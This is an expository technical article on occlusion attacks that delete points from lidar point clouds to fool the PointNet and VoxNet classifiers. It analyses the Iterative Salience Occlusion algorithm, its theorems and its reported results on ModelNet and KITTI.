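# Occlusion attacks on deep learning for lidar point clouds

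## Lidar, point clouds and the networks that read them

Lidar measures distance with laser light. A lidar sensor sends out short pulses, times how long each takes to come back from whatever it hits, and turns those times into a set of 3D positions called a point cloud. Self-driving cars, drones and survey aircraft carry lidar sensors, and engineers train neural networks to recognise objects in the point clouds.

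An occlusion attack deletes some of the points, without adding or moving any, so that the network mislabels the object. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, built an attack of this kind, Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), and ran it against two classifiers, PointNet and VoxNet. A classifier labels a single object already cut out of the scene, while a detector has to find, box and label the objects in a whole scene.

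### From pulse to point

Light makes the trip twice, out and back, so a pulse that returns after a time $t$ has hit something at distance $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. For a car 30 metres away, $t$ is 200 nanoseconds. The sensor also records the direction of the beam, and a distance together with a horizontal angle $\theta$ and a vertical angle $\varphi$ fixes a position:

$$x = d\cos\varphi\cos\theta,\quad y = d\cos\varphi\sin\theta,\quad z = d\sin\varphi$$

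A point cloud is a large set of such positions. It has no order, since shuffling the list changes nothing about the scene, and it has no fixed length. When a lidar pulse goes into the sky and doesn't return, the list is one entry shorter, whereas a dead pixel in a camera image leaves a black dot. So any network that reads point clouds has to handle missing points routinely.

Point density falls sharply with distance. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, in *Vision meets Robotics*, recorded KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, with a spinning scanner mounted on a car. The scanner has 64 beams spread over 26.8 degrees vertically and a quoted angular resolution of 0.09 degrees. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring points lie about 1.6 cm apart sideways and 7.4 cm apart vertically at 10 metres, and 7.9 cm and 37 cm apart at 50 metres. The number of points on an object falls with the square of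 its distance, so a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide would get roughly 730 points at 10 metres and 29 at 50. These estimates are too high. At that resolution, 64 beams would give 256,000 points per turn, but a stored KITTI scan holds about 120,000 on average.

A scan also captures only the surfaces that face the laser, so a car seen from behind is mostly a tailgate and a bumper. Wu, Song and colleagues (2014), in *3D ShapeNets*, handled this for depth cameras by dividing space into the free region in front of the visible surface, the surface itself, and everything behind it, which they treated as missing data. Other objects can hide part of the visible side too, so KITTI's human labels include a level of occlusion for each object.

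### A grid or a list

Maturana and Scherer (2015), in *VoxNet*, dealt with the irregular list by getting rid of it. They laid a grid of 32 × 32 × 32 cells, or voxels, over the object and recorded for each cell whether the laser had hit something there. In the simplest version, the hit grid, a cell holds 1 if at least one point falls inside it and 0 otherwise. Their default was a density grid, which also traces the beams that passed through a cell without stopping. It stores

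$$\frac{1 + \text{hits}}{2 + \text{hits} + \text{passes}}$$

so a cell that no beam ever reached sits at one half, undecided between full and empty.

VoxNet then applies 3D convolutions to the grid. A convolution slides a small filter across the cells and computes the same weighted sum at each position. The first layer has 32 filters, each a cube five cells wide, which move in steps of two cells. A second layer has 32 filters three cells wide, a pooling layer keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 × 2 block, and two fully connected layers turn the result into a score for each class. Deleting a point from a hit grid has no effect while another point shares its cell. Once the cell is empty, the change can affect the output of every first-layer filter at between 8 and 27 positions (away from the edges of the grid), and it spreads through the later layers.

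Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, kept the list. They objected that a grid makes the data needlessly bulky and blurs it through rounding. In PointNet each point goes alone through the same small network $h$, which turns its three coordinates into $K$ numbers, called features; $K$ is 1,024 in their standard version. The next step, max pooling, keeps for each feature only the largest value that any point in the cloud attains. A second network $\gamma$ classifies the object from those 1,024 maxima and nothing else. For a point cloud $S$ the whole classifier is

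$$f(S) = \gamma\left(\max_{x \in S} h(x)\right)$$

where the maximum is taken separately for each feature.

The network takes a maximum because the maximum of a set is the same however its members are listed, so the order of the points doesn't affect the output. Averages have this property too, but in Qi and colleagues' comparison max pooling reached 87.1% accuracy and average pooling 83.8%. An ordinary network given the raw list of coordinates reached 24.2%, and sorting the list first raised that only to 45.0%.

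The full PointNet also has two small alignment networks, which raise accuracy to 89.2%. Each computes a transformation from the whole cloud and applies it before pooling, so each point's features depend on the other points. This complicates the formula slightly, and the analysis below is exact only for the version without these networks.

### The critical set

Most points in a PointNet input contribute nothing to the pooled features, because for each feature some other point has a higher value. Suppose a cloud has three points and $h$ gives each point two features: (5, 1) for A, (2, 4) for B and (3, 3) for C. The maxima are 5 and 4. Deleting C doesn't change them, so $\gamma$ receives the same input and the answer can't change. Deleting A lowers the first maximum to 3, which now comes from C.

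A and B form the critical set of this cloud. Wicker and Kwiatkowska define it by removal. Write $L(S)$ for the pooled features, the network's internal description of the object. Then

$$C_S = \{\,x \in S : L(S \setminus \{x\}) \neq L(S)\,\}$$

is the set of points whose removal, one at a time, changes that description. Qi and colleagues had arrived at nearly the same set from the other side. They proved that every cloud $S$ has a subset $C_S$ of at most $K$ points, and a larger set $N_S$, such that $f(T) = f(S)$ for any cloud $T$ that contains $C_S$ and stays inside $N_S$. The proof is short. For each of the $K$ features, pick one point that attains the maximum, and let $C_S$ be the collection of points picked. As long as they all survive, every maximum survives. $N_S$ consists of all the positions where an extra point would not exceed any maximum. (The two definitions come apart only when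 points tie for a maximum: removing either one changes nothing, but one of them has to stay.)

With $K = 1024$ and a cloud of 1,024 points, the theorem's bound of $K$ points would allow every point to be critical. But on 1,000 test objects of 2,048 points each, Wicker and Kwiatkowska found critical sets of around 450 to 500 points, roughly a quarter of the cloud. Qi and colleagues plotted the critical points of sample objects and found that the points roughly traced each object's skeleton.

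### ModelNet and KITTI

Nearly all the early experiments use ModelNet, which contains no lidar data. Wu and colleagues built it from computer-drawn 3D models downloaded from 3D Warehouse and from a search engine covering 261 model websites. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked the category labels, and the researchers then went through the models by hand, removing stray objects and discarding unrealistic shapes. The original collection had 151,128 models in 660 categories, while *Volumetric and Multi-View CNNs for Object Classification on 3D Data* (2016) gives 127,915 in 662.

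Researchers mostly report results on two subsets of ModelNet. ModelNet40 has 12,311 models in 40 categories, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. ModelNet10 has 4,899 models in ten categories of household object, such as beds, chairs and toilets. VoxNet scored 83% on ModelNet40 and 92% on ModelNet10.

Qi and colleagues turned each drawn model into a point cloud by scattering 1,024 points evenly over its surface and scaling the result to fit a sphere of radius one. A chair sampled this way has equally dense points on its back, its front and the underside of its seat, which no scanner could produce from one position. When Maturana and Scherer trained VoxNet on ModelNet10 and tested it on depth-camera scans of real rooms, it classified 34% of objects correctly, compared with 71% when they trained it on similar scans. Some of that gap may come from background clutter, which they had left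 in the test crops. Still, robustness figures from ModelNet are measured on complete, tidy objects, and it would be risky to assume they hold for objects scanned on a road.

The main check on this uses KITTI, a dataset of traffic recorded in and around Karlsruhe in autumn 2011, with hand-labelled 3D boxes around cars, vans, trucks, pedestrians, cyclists and trams. Wicker and Kwiatkowska cut out the points inside these boxes to get 5,000 objects, which a network had to classify as car, truck or other. They kept only boxes with enough points for the object to be easy to recognise. The test therefore includes the gaps found in real lidar data, but it leaves out distant, sparsely sampled objects, for which losing a few points might matter most.

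### What counts as an occlusion attack

Formally, an occlusion of a cloud $x$ is any subset $x'$ of it. The attacker looks for the occlusion that changes the output of the network $N$ with the fewest deletions:

$$\min_{x' \subseteq x}\; |x| - |x'| \quad \text{subject to} \quad N(x') \neq N(x)$$

where $|x|$ is the number of points in $x$. A cloud of 1,024 points has $2^{1024}$ subsets, a number with 309 digits, so trying them all is out of the question and an attack needs some way to guess which points matter.

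The term "occlusion" is slightly misleading, because the definition lets an attacker remove any subset of points, including points scattered across the object whose neighbours stay in place. A real obstacle, such as a lamp post in front of a car, hides a connected patch of the car and adds its own points to the scan.

Adding points and shifting points are different attacks, and a network may withstand one but not the other. Qi and colleagues tested them separately. They found that PointNet stayed above 80% accuracy when a fifth of the points were outliers, but only if its training data had included outliers. Wicker and Kwiatkowska left shifting aside for a practical reason. Popular attacks on image classifiers change every pixel slightly. Doing the same to every point in a cloud can destroy the shape that lets a person recognise the object, so it becomes unclear whether the network's answer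 is wrong.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the network. A white-box attacker has the network's inputs, outputs, architecture and weights, and so can read PointNet's pooled features and find which point supplied each maximum. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs or, in the most restricted case, has only a fixed set of input-output pairs. White-box results are useful for estimating the worst case, but black-box results are closer to what an outsider could do to someone else's system.

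### Random deletion and the belief of 2017

Qi and colleagues had good grounds for calling PointNet robust to missing data. Their plain max-pooling version had 87.1% accuracy on ModelNet40. When they deleted half of the points in each test object, accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points with random sampling and by 2.4 with furthest-point sampling, which spreads the sample out by always taking the point furthest from those already chosen.

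The conference version of *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2017) added a supplement comparing the network with VoxNet. Both networks trained on the same objects, with 1,024 points per object, and were then tested with points deleted at random. VoxNet had the advantage of averaging its predictions over 12 viewpoints, while PointNet used one.

| Share of points missing | PointNet accuracy | VoxNet accuracy |
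|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.1% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 46.0% |
| 75% | 74.0% | 18.5% |
| 87.5% | 59.2% | 13.3% |
| 93.75% | 33.2% | 10.2% |

In the last row of the table, with only 64 points left, PointNet still classifies a third of the objects correctly out of 40 possible classes. VoxNet loses nearly half its accuracy when half the points are removed. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to PointNet's critical set, the limited collection of points it uses to summarise a shape. Losing any of the other points does not change that summary.

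That explanation is incomplete. The theorem guarantees the same output only if every critical point survives. If about a quarter of a cloud is critical, randomly deleting half the cloud removes about half of the critical points, so the theorem's condition almost never holds. Accuracy most likely stays high because of redundancy. Qi and colleagues note that $h$ is continuous, which means that nearby points have similar features. When random deletion removes a critical point, a close neighbour probably remains and supplies almost the same maximum.

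The theorem and the redundancy offer little protection against an attacker who chooses which points to delete. The attacker can delete a critical point, then the point that replaces it, and so on until the maximum drops. Qi and colleagues did not test this case, and in 2019 Wicker and Kwiatkowska knew of no work on the robustness of 3D networks that went beyond random occlusion.

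## How Iterative Salience Occlusion chooses points to delete

Let $k^*$ be the smallest number of points whose deletion makes the network mislabel a cloud $x$ of $n$ points. Wicker and Kwiatkowska designed ISO to find a set of exactly $k^*$ points whose deletion has this effect, among the cloud's $2^n - 1$ nonempty subsets.

Testing every small deletion before trying larger ones quickly becomes too slow. Qi and colleagues measured PointNet's speed at around 1,000 objects a second on a graphics card. At that speed, testing every pair of points in a 1,024-point cloud takes nine minutes, every triple takes two days, and every set of five takes nearly 300 years. The examples that Wicker and Kwiatkowska highlight needed more than five deletions. ISO removed 26 points from a car that PointNet had recognised with 94% confidence, and PointNet classified the result as a sofa. Removing 32 of 2,048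 points from a man in a winter coat changed the classification to a plant, and there are about $3 \times 10^{70}$ ways to pick 32 points from 2,048.

A fast exact method probably doesn't exist either. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether at most $k$ changes to the input can flip the answer of a multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network. No known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This problem is closely related to choosing points to delete, but it allows features to be switched on as well as off, so the proof doesn't directly apply to deletion. In *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020) looked for the fewest points to move or add, and described that problem as NP-hard in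 general. To get around this, they replaced each yes-or-no choice of a point with a number between 0 and 1, which a gradient method can adjust.

ISO keeps the yes-or-no choices and cuts down the candidates by considering only critical points.

### One pass of the algorithm

ISO keeps a working copy $x'$ of the cloud, which starts out complete. Write $y$ for the correct label and $N_y$ for the network's confidence in it. One pass goes like this:

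1. Compute the critical set of $x'$ and put its points in some order.
2. Take the points in that order. If the network already mislabels $x'$, stop. Otherwise work out $N_y$ with the next point missing, and delete the point if the confidence does not rise.
3. Take the deleted points one at a time and put each one back if the network still errs with it in place.
4. If the network errs but the search has not finished, return to the full cloud and start again with a different order.

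Sometimes ISO deletes the whole critical set without changing the predicted label. It then keeps those deletions and computes a new critical set from the remaining points in the next pass.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska say little about the order, except that it should depend on saliency in some way and that no order should repeat until ISO has used all the others. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), a survey, describes the method as picking critical points at random and testing them one by one. That fits Wicker and Kwiatkowska's remark that ISO explores randomly, but it leaves out the third step, in which ISO puts points back. This step is important because a random order is bound to delete some points that didn't need to be deleted.

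### Six points, worked through

Take a cloud of six points and a network with three features:

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| d | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| f | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The network takes the maximum of each column and adds the three maxima. It outputs "car" when the sum is above 10.5, with more confidence for larger sums. With all six points, the maxima are 5, 6 and 4, so the sum is 15. They come from points a, c and e, which form the critical set. Suppose ISO orders these points a, e, c.

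| Step | Points left | Maxima | Sum | Label | Critical points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a b c d e f | 5, 6, 4 | 15 | car | a, c, e |
| Delete a | b c d e f | 4, 6, 4 | 14 | car | b, c, e |
| Delete e | b c d f | 4, 6, 3 | 13 | car | b, c, f |
| Delete c | b d f | 4, 2, 3 | 9 | not car | b, d, f |
| Restore a | a b d f | 5, 2, 3 | 10 | not car | a, d, f |

ISO then tries restoring e, which would bring the sum to 11, and c, which would bring it to 14. Either would make the network's prediction correct again, so ISO leaves both points deleted, and only two of its three deletions were needed.

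The last column shows why PointNet can withstand some deletions. When a is deleted, b takes over the first maximum and becomes critical, and d replaces c in the same way. Wicker and Kwiatkowska give this as the reason PointNet's accuracy doesn't drop to zero as soon as ISO has deleted as many points as the critical set contains.

It also shows that critical points vary widely in their value to an attacker. Deleting a lowers the sum by only 1, because b has the next highest value in that column, 4. Deleting c lowers it by 4, because the next highest value in its column is d's 2. Of the 15 possible pairs, only three flip the label when deleted, and all of them include c: a and c, c and d, and c and e. No single deletion takes the sum below 11, so $k^* = 2$.

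An attacker who can see the features can use these gaps directly, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) did with the point-detach attack in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*. For every feature, they took the difference between the largest and second-largest values and weighted it by how strongly the true class's score depends on that feature. They deleted the point with the highest total, recomputed all the totals, and repeated this until they had made a fixed number of deletions. In the example, every weight is 1, so the totals are 1 for a, 4 for c and 1 for e. The attack deletes c first, and the sum falls to 11. The new totals are 1 each for a, d and e, and deleting any one of them completes the attack, with no points to restore.

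### Setting the attacker's goal

ISO's inputs include a stopping function $g$, which takes the network, the label, the original cloud and the current one, and returns true when the search should end. (The pseudocode has "while $g$", which would end most searches before they began, but the accompanying text makes it clear that the loop should run until $g$ is true.) Wicker and Kwiatkowska list three goals that $g$ can express: any wrong label, $N(x') \neq N(x)$; one particular wrong label, $N(x') = y'$; or a loss of confidence greater than $k$, $N_y(x) - N_y(x') > k$. $g$ can also set a time limit, which is why they call the algorithm "anytime".

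Only the first of these goals suits the rest of the procedure well. The deletion step lowers confidence in the correct label, regardless of which wrong label then scores highest. If an attacker wants a car classified as a truck, ISO has to return to the full cloud after any other wrong label and start again, until an order of deletions happens to end in "truck".

With the confidence goal, the problem is instead that ISO can delete more points than necessary. It checks $g$ only between passes, and within a pass it stops deleting only when the label changes. If the attacker wants to lower the confidence by ten percentage points, ISO may delete the entire critical set before checking whether the first few deletions were enough. The restoring step can't fix this because it checks only the label. Both problems would be easy to fix by checking $g$ after each deletion.

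### Saliency in VoxNet

VoxNet has no critical set in the same sense, because its convolutions let every occupied cell influence the values that reach the final layers. If a cell counts as critical whenever removing it changes those values, nearly every occupied cell is critical, so this definition doesn't help an attacker choose a small number to delete.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska replaced the yes-or-no test with a saliency score. They scored each cell by comparing its activation after convolution with those of the other cells in the same pooling block, because pooling passes on only the largest activation. Neighbouring cells can share one value because VoxNet's first filter moves in steps of two. They then scaled the scores over the whole object and called the top 25% of cells critical.

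The 25% cut-off was chosen for consistency with PointNet, whose critical sets had been about a quarter of the cloud. It doesn't correspond to any change in VoxNet. It still seems to have worked well enough as a way to shortlist cells, since ISO needed 56 deletions on the VoxNet version of the same car. But ISO doesn't test a cell just below the cut-off in the first pass, even if that cell would have been useful in combination with others. If the first pass already produces an error, ISO goes back to the full grid and applies the same cut-off again.

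### Finding the critical set by queries alone

As described so far, ISO requires access to the pooled features, which makes it a white-box attack. Wicker and Kwiatkowska state in their first theorem that this access is unnecessary for PointNet. An attacker can delete each point in turn, query the network and check whether the output changes. If the point is not critical, the pooled features and therefore the output stay the same. Deleting a critical point changes the pooled features and, by the theorem, the output as well, provided all the weights in the fully connected layers are non-zero. Zhang and colleagues also state that the output changes if and only if the missing point is critical.

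The second half of that argument is flawed because PointNet's hidden layers use ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, z)$. These units output zero for every negative input, so changing $z$ from one negative value to another does not change the output.

The six points show this if the final layers receive the sum $s$ of the maxima only through a single unit, $\max(0, 12 - s)$, and classify the cloud as "car" while the unit's output is below 1.5. The labels are the same as before, and every weight is non-zero. For the full cloud, $s = 15$, so the unit outputs 0. Deleting a lowers $s$ to 14 and leaves the output at 0, and the same goes for e. Deleting c lowers $s$ to 11 and raises the output to 1. An attacker relying on queries would conclude that c is the only critical point, when there are three.

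The failure is probably rare in the real PointNet, because each feature feeds 512 units in the next layer, and all of them would have to block a change in that feature to cancel its effect.

ISO loses little even when this happens, because deleting a point that doesn't change the output can't lower the confidence at that step. In the example, ISO would delete c, find on the next pass that deleting a, d or e now changes the output, and finish with two deletions as before.

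Wicker and Kwiatkowska ran both versions on objects cut from KITTI scans. The query-only version matched the white-box version's reported accuracy at every level of deletion, so any critical points it missed did not visibly affect the results. On PointNet, an attack took an average of 24.28 seconds with the query-only version and 5.06 seconds with the white-box version. On VoxNet, the times were 1.44 and 1.16 seconds. The query-only version was probably slower on PointNet because it needs one query for every point in the cloud to find the critical set, and ISO repeats that search on each pass.

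The attacker needs to see the network's confidences. If the network returns only a label, all six single deletions in the example come back as "car" and the attacker learns nothing. ISO's deletion rule also compares confidences, so it would fail too.

Qi and colleagues built each of PointNet's two alignment networks as a small PointNet with its own max pooling over the whole cloud. Deleting a point that supplies one of the maxima in these networks can change the transformation, which changes the features of every other point. Such a point is critical by the removal definition even if it supplies none of the final 1,024 maxima. An attacker would miss it by checking only which points supply those final maxima, but would probably find it by deleting points and observing the output.

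### Does ISO find the smallest deletion?

According to the second theorem, if $g$ lets the search run until ISO has tried every order of the critical set, ISO finds a wrong answer whenever one exists, using the fewest possible deletions. Wicker and Kwiatkowska therefore call ISO a verification method, their term for an algorithm guaranteed either to find a minimal adversarial example or to show that none exists.

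The proof has two parts. First, trying every order is an exhaustive search, so ISO will find a successful deletion if one exists. Second, for each order, the restoring step puts back everything that didn't need to be deleted, so what stays deleted must be minimal.

The restoring step aims for a set of deletions that is minimal in the sense that no point can be spared, but such a set can still contain more than $k^*$ points. This happens in the six-point example if the threshold is raised so that the network answers "car" only while the sum is above 13.5. Deleting points in the order a, e, c lowers the sum to 14 and then to 13, so the network errs after two deletions. Restoring either point returns the sum to 14 and the label to "car", so ISO keeps both deletions, even though deleting c alone would have lowered the sum to 11. The order e, a, c gives the same result, and the other four orders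 end with c alone. The theorem therefore requires trying all the orders and recording the best result so far. The pseudocode keeps no such record and discards each successful set of deletions when it returns to the full cloud. Wicker and Kwiatkowska mention that a slight change would make ISO return the best example it has found.

Even trying every order can miss the smallest set of deletions, because ISO computes the critical set only at the start of a pass. Suppose the threshold is 10.5 again and d's second feature is 3 instead of 2. The critical set is still a, c and e. Deleting any two of them leaves the sum at 11 or more, and deleting all three brings it to 10, so each of the six orders ends with three deletions and nothing to restore. But deleting just c and d also brings the sum to 10, with maxima of 5, 1 and 4. ISO never finds this pair because d becomes critical only after c is deleted,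 and by the time ISO computes a new critical set, it has already reached an error and gone back to the start. Zhang and colleagues' attack finds the pair because it recomputes after each deletion, and c has the largest gap at first, then d.

The rule against raising confidence causes a separate failure. Consider three points with two features each: p (2, 0), q (0, 2) and r (1, 1). Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the two maxima, and let the network answer "car" while

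$$3\,|m_1 - m_2| + m_1 + m_2 > 3$$

Two ReLU units are enough to compute the absolute difference, so this is a legitimate, if odd, PointNet.

| Points deleted | Maxima | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 2 | 4 | car |
| p | 1, 2 | 6 | car |
| q | 2, 1 | 6 | car |
| p and q | 1, 1 | 2 | not car |

Deleting either p or q alone raises the confidence, so ISO doesn't delete either. The critical set contains no other points, so ISO finishes without deleting any, although deleting both p and q would have worked. The theorem's first claim also fails here, because a successful deletion exists and ISO doesn't find it.

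It is harder to say how often trained networks behave like this. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, argue that points interact strongly and that attacks which judge them one at a time miss this. Their attack moves points rather than deleting them. It starts from the 256 points with the steepest gradients and uses second derivatives to pick a group whose movements should reinforce one another. It fooled PointNet on every ModelNet40 object they tried by moving 34 points, while Kim and colleagues' method succeeded on 89.38% with 36. The comparison is weaker than these figures suggest, because they tuned their own attack for maximum success but ran the other sparse attacks at their published settings. The result is some evidence that combinations of points matter, but it doesn't measure how many deletions ISO's rule discards.

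Recomputing the critical set after each deletion and dropping the confidence rule would fix both failures. For plain max pooling, and as long as no two points tie for a maximum, trying every deletion order would then find a smallest successful set, but this would be impractical. A cloud with 450 critical points has $450!$ orders, or about $10^{1000}$, while a cloud of 2,048 points has only about $10^{616}$ subsets. Many orders lead to the same set, so the guaranteed version of ISO could take far longer than the brute-force search it was meant to replace.

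### What a run of a few seconds establishes

In the experiments, ISO was limited to two seconds per object on ModelNet10 and five on ModelNet40. A run that short can try only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so the second theorem wouldn't apply to it even if the theorem were sound. This makes it hard to defend Wicker and Kwiatkowska's conclusion, which attributes the result to a "black-box verification approach".

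A successful run still gives an upper bound on the smallest successful deletion, and this bound doesn't depend on either theorem. If ISO deletes 26 points and PointNet then classifies the car as a sofa, $k^* \leq 26$ for that car and that network, which anyone can confirm by running PointNet once on the remaining points. The true minimum could be close to 26, such as 25, or much smaller, such as 6.

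A failed run proves nothing about $k^*$. Proving that no deletion of a given size can succeed requires ruling out every deletion of that size, as the six-point example did for single points. For a real cloud of 1,024 points, the nine-minute search through all pairs could establish that $k^*$ is at least 3, which is still far below 26. Certified defences provide a lower bound by proving that a certain number of deletions cannot change the answer. *PointCert* (2023) tested such defences with Wicker and Kwiatkowska's attack, which provides an upper bound.

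The bound also means that accuracy measured under ISO can overestimate worst-case accuracy but not underestimate it. If ISO misses a successful deletion of a given size, the object counts as correctly classified at that size, even though a better attack would have made the model misclassify it.

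## Random and targeted deletion compared

To measure how much more damaging targeted deletions are than random ones, Wicker and Kwiatkowska retrained PointNet and VoxNet for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and objects cut from KITTI. They then drew 200 test objects per network and ran ISO on them, with a limit of two seconds per object on ModelNet10 and five on ModelNet40. For the baseline, they deleted each object's points in a single random order until the network misclassified it, and recorded how many points they had deleted.

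The table gives the accuracy that remained, in per cent.

| Network | Objects | Intact | 25% deleted, random | 25% deleted, ISO | 50% deleted, random | 50% deleted, ISO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | ModelNet10 | 86.1 | 84.0 | 27 | 83.0 | 5 |
| PointNet | ModelNet40 | 82.5 | 79.4 | 17.9 | 78.2 | 4.1 |
| PointNet | KITTI | 73.0 | 72.5 | 49.5 | 72.0 | 37.5 |
| VoxNet | ModelNet10 | 79.8 | 72.1 | 1.0 | 66.9 | 0 |
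| VoxNet | ModelNet40 | 76.1 | 60.9 | 0 | 39.1 | 0 |
| VoxNet | KITTI | 71.5 | 55.5 | 0 | 30.0 | 0 |

Deleting a random quarter of the points lowers PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 by 3.1 percentage points, while deleting a quarter chosen by ISO lowers it by 64.6. When 75% of the points are deleted, ISO reduces the accuracy of all six networks to 0%, while random deletion leaves PointNet at 74.3% on ModelNet40.

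Wicker and Kwiatkowska conclude that random occlusion overestimates robustness by around 60%. That fits the gaps on ModelNet at 25% deletion, which run from 57 to 71 percentage points, but the gap for PointNet on KITTI is only 23 points. They also claim that ISO takes every model below 10% accuracy once it can delete half of the data, but PointNet on KITTI stays at 37.5%.

A sample of 200 objects gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, far too small to explain gaps of this size. However, the ModelNet results can't be plain counts out of 200, since 79.4% of 200 is 158.8 objects. Wicker and Kwiatkowska also report that all their networks came within 4% of the published accuracies, yet VoxNet starts at 79.8% on ModelNet10, where its published score is 92%. An unlucky sample is unlikely to account for that difference, so they may have attacked a weaker VoxNet than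 the published one. Small differences between rows are therefore weak evidence.

ISO also has an advantage besides its better choice of points. It can test its deletions, undo them and try other orders, while the baseline gets only one order. Some of the gap must come from this searching, and the experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of choosing better points.

In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) came closer to isolating the effect of which points are deleted. They deleted 200 of the 1,024 points from every ModelNet40 object, without searching for the smallest deletion. PointNet's accuracy was 87.7% when they picked the points at random and 58.1% when they used the best strategy they found for picking from the critical set. Targeting critical points therefore helps an attacker even without ISO's trial and error. The paper's gradient-based ranking of points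 lowered accuracy further, to 44.3%.

### What the 6.5% figure covers

The experiment's best-known result is in the abstract, where Wicker and Kwiatkowska write that in the worst case "these networks" fall to 0% accuracy after losing at most 6.5% of the occupied input space. The worst case is VoxNet trained on ModelNet40. VoxNet trained on ModelNet10 still classified 1.0% of objects correctly after losing a quarter of its input, and PointNet on ModelNet40 classified 4.1% correctly after losing half.

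"Occupied input space" means slightly different things in the VoxNet and PointNet rows of the table. For VoxNet, each deletion empties a whole grid cell, which may hold several points, so losing 6.5% of the cells is not the same as losing 6.5% of the points.

These conditions are easily left out when results are cited. *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (2023) lists ISO in a table of attacks with a success rate of 100% but doesn't give the amount it deletes. For PointNet, that rate is correct only if the attacker may delete well over half of the object.

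The individual examples look far more alarming than the averages. PointNet labelled the man in the coat as a plant after he had lost only 32 of his 2,048 points, or 1.6%. Wicker and Kwiatkowska chose this example as an illustration and don't say how typical it is, but the table allows a rough estimate. They describe the fall in accuracy under ISO as exponential, and the values for PointNet on ModelNet40 at 0%, 25% and 50% deletion fit that well, with accuracy halving for about every 11% of the points deleted. If the same curve holds for very small deletions, removing 32 points would reduce accuracy from 82.5% to about 75%. About one in eleven of the objects that PointNet had recognised would then be misclassified after losing 32 points or fewer, and half of them would take more than 230 deletions.

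### Objects cut from real scans

PointNet was most robust on the 5,000 densely scanned KITTI objects, which Wicker and Kwiatkowska used it to classify as cars, trucks or other objects. It still scored 49.5% after ISO deleted a quarter of the points.

This doesn't show that real lidar objects are harder to attack than computer-drawn ones, because VoxNet fell to 0% at the same level of deletion on the same task. The number of classes may matter more, since ISO can succeed by reaching any of 39 wrong labels on ModelNet40 but only two on KITTI. Cars also greatly outnumber trucks in KITTI. If the same is true of the 5,000 objects, and if PointNet tends to predict "car" when it has little information, most of the objects' labels would be hard to change for reasons unrelated to robustness. Results for each class would help to settle this, but Wicker and Kwiatkowska give only the overall accuracy.

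The KITTI test is also the only one with running times, averaged over the objects that the network had classified correctly to begin with:

| Network | Random deletion | White-box ISO | Black-box ISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 3.54 s | 5.06 s | 24.28 s |
| VoxNet | 0.45 s | 1.16 s | 1.44 s |

The black-box attack on PointNet is much slower than the four seconds per object that Wicker and Kwiatkowska give for their black-box approach in the paper's conclusion. They don't give a time limit for KITTI, but it can't have been a strict five seconds if the average time was 24 seconds.

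Random deletion takes almost as long as white-box ISO on PointNet. It doesn't have to work out which points matter, but it deletes far more points before the network makes a mistake, and it has to run the network again after each deletion. A few seconds per object hardly matters when testing a network offline, but it would be a problem for an attacker trying to respond to a moving car, because KITTI's scanner completes ten turns a second.

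All of these tests also leave out the step where a driving system finds the object, and missing points could disrupt that step too.

### Protection or target list

Qi and colleagues treated a small critical set as protection against missing points. Wicker and Kwiatkowska argued that in practice the critical set is a weak point. They accept that a small set helps against random loss, because the chance that a randomly chosen point is critical is the size of the critical set divided by the size of the cloud. But ISO deletes only critical points, so a small set also leaves it fewer points to go through. Zhang and colleagues had made much the same objection to PointNet's claimed robustness two months earlier.

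There is good evidence that PointNet does not need the critical points, although both sides assume it does. In *Learning to Sample*, Dovrat, Lang and Avidan (2018) concluded that "the critical set is not that critical" after they deleted the entire set from every ModelNet40 test object at once and PointNet's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 87.7%.

This seems at first to conflict with the results for ISO. The critical sets in Wicker and Kwiatkowska's clouds held about a quarter of the points. Deleting that many points with ISO reduces PointNet's accuracy to 17.9%, while deleting the whole critical set barely lowers it.

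Deleting the whole critical set can leave the label unchanged, partly because other points replace the lost maxima with almost the same values, as they do under random deletion. Dovrat and colleagues add that the classifier gets far more pooled features than it needs, 1,024 numbers to pick one of 40 classes, so many different sets of maxima lead to the same label. The deletion therefore lowers many features slightly, and the result is probably much like a slightly different sampling of the same object.

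ISO is more selective, sparing the critical points whose loss would raise the network's confidence in the correct label. On later passes, it also targets the points that have become critical in place of those already deleted. The damage can then build up in the features that support the correct label, while the features that support a wrong one stay intact. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would account for both results. It would also mean that membership in the critical set is a fairly poor indicator of how useful a point is to an attacker.

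Qi and colleagues proved that the critical points are enough for recognition, but many other sets of points are also enough. Dovrat and colleagues kept only the 256 points that supplied the most features, and the plain version of PointNet scored 86.3%, compared with 87.3% on the full clouds and 81.2% on 256 evenly spread points. With only 64 points, it scored 49.4% on evenly spread points and 45.6% on those that supplied the most features. Dovrat and colleagues also trained a separate network to choose the points that PointNet would classify best, and its choices covered the critical set no better than a random sample did.

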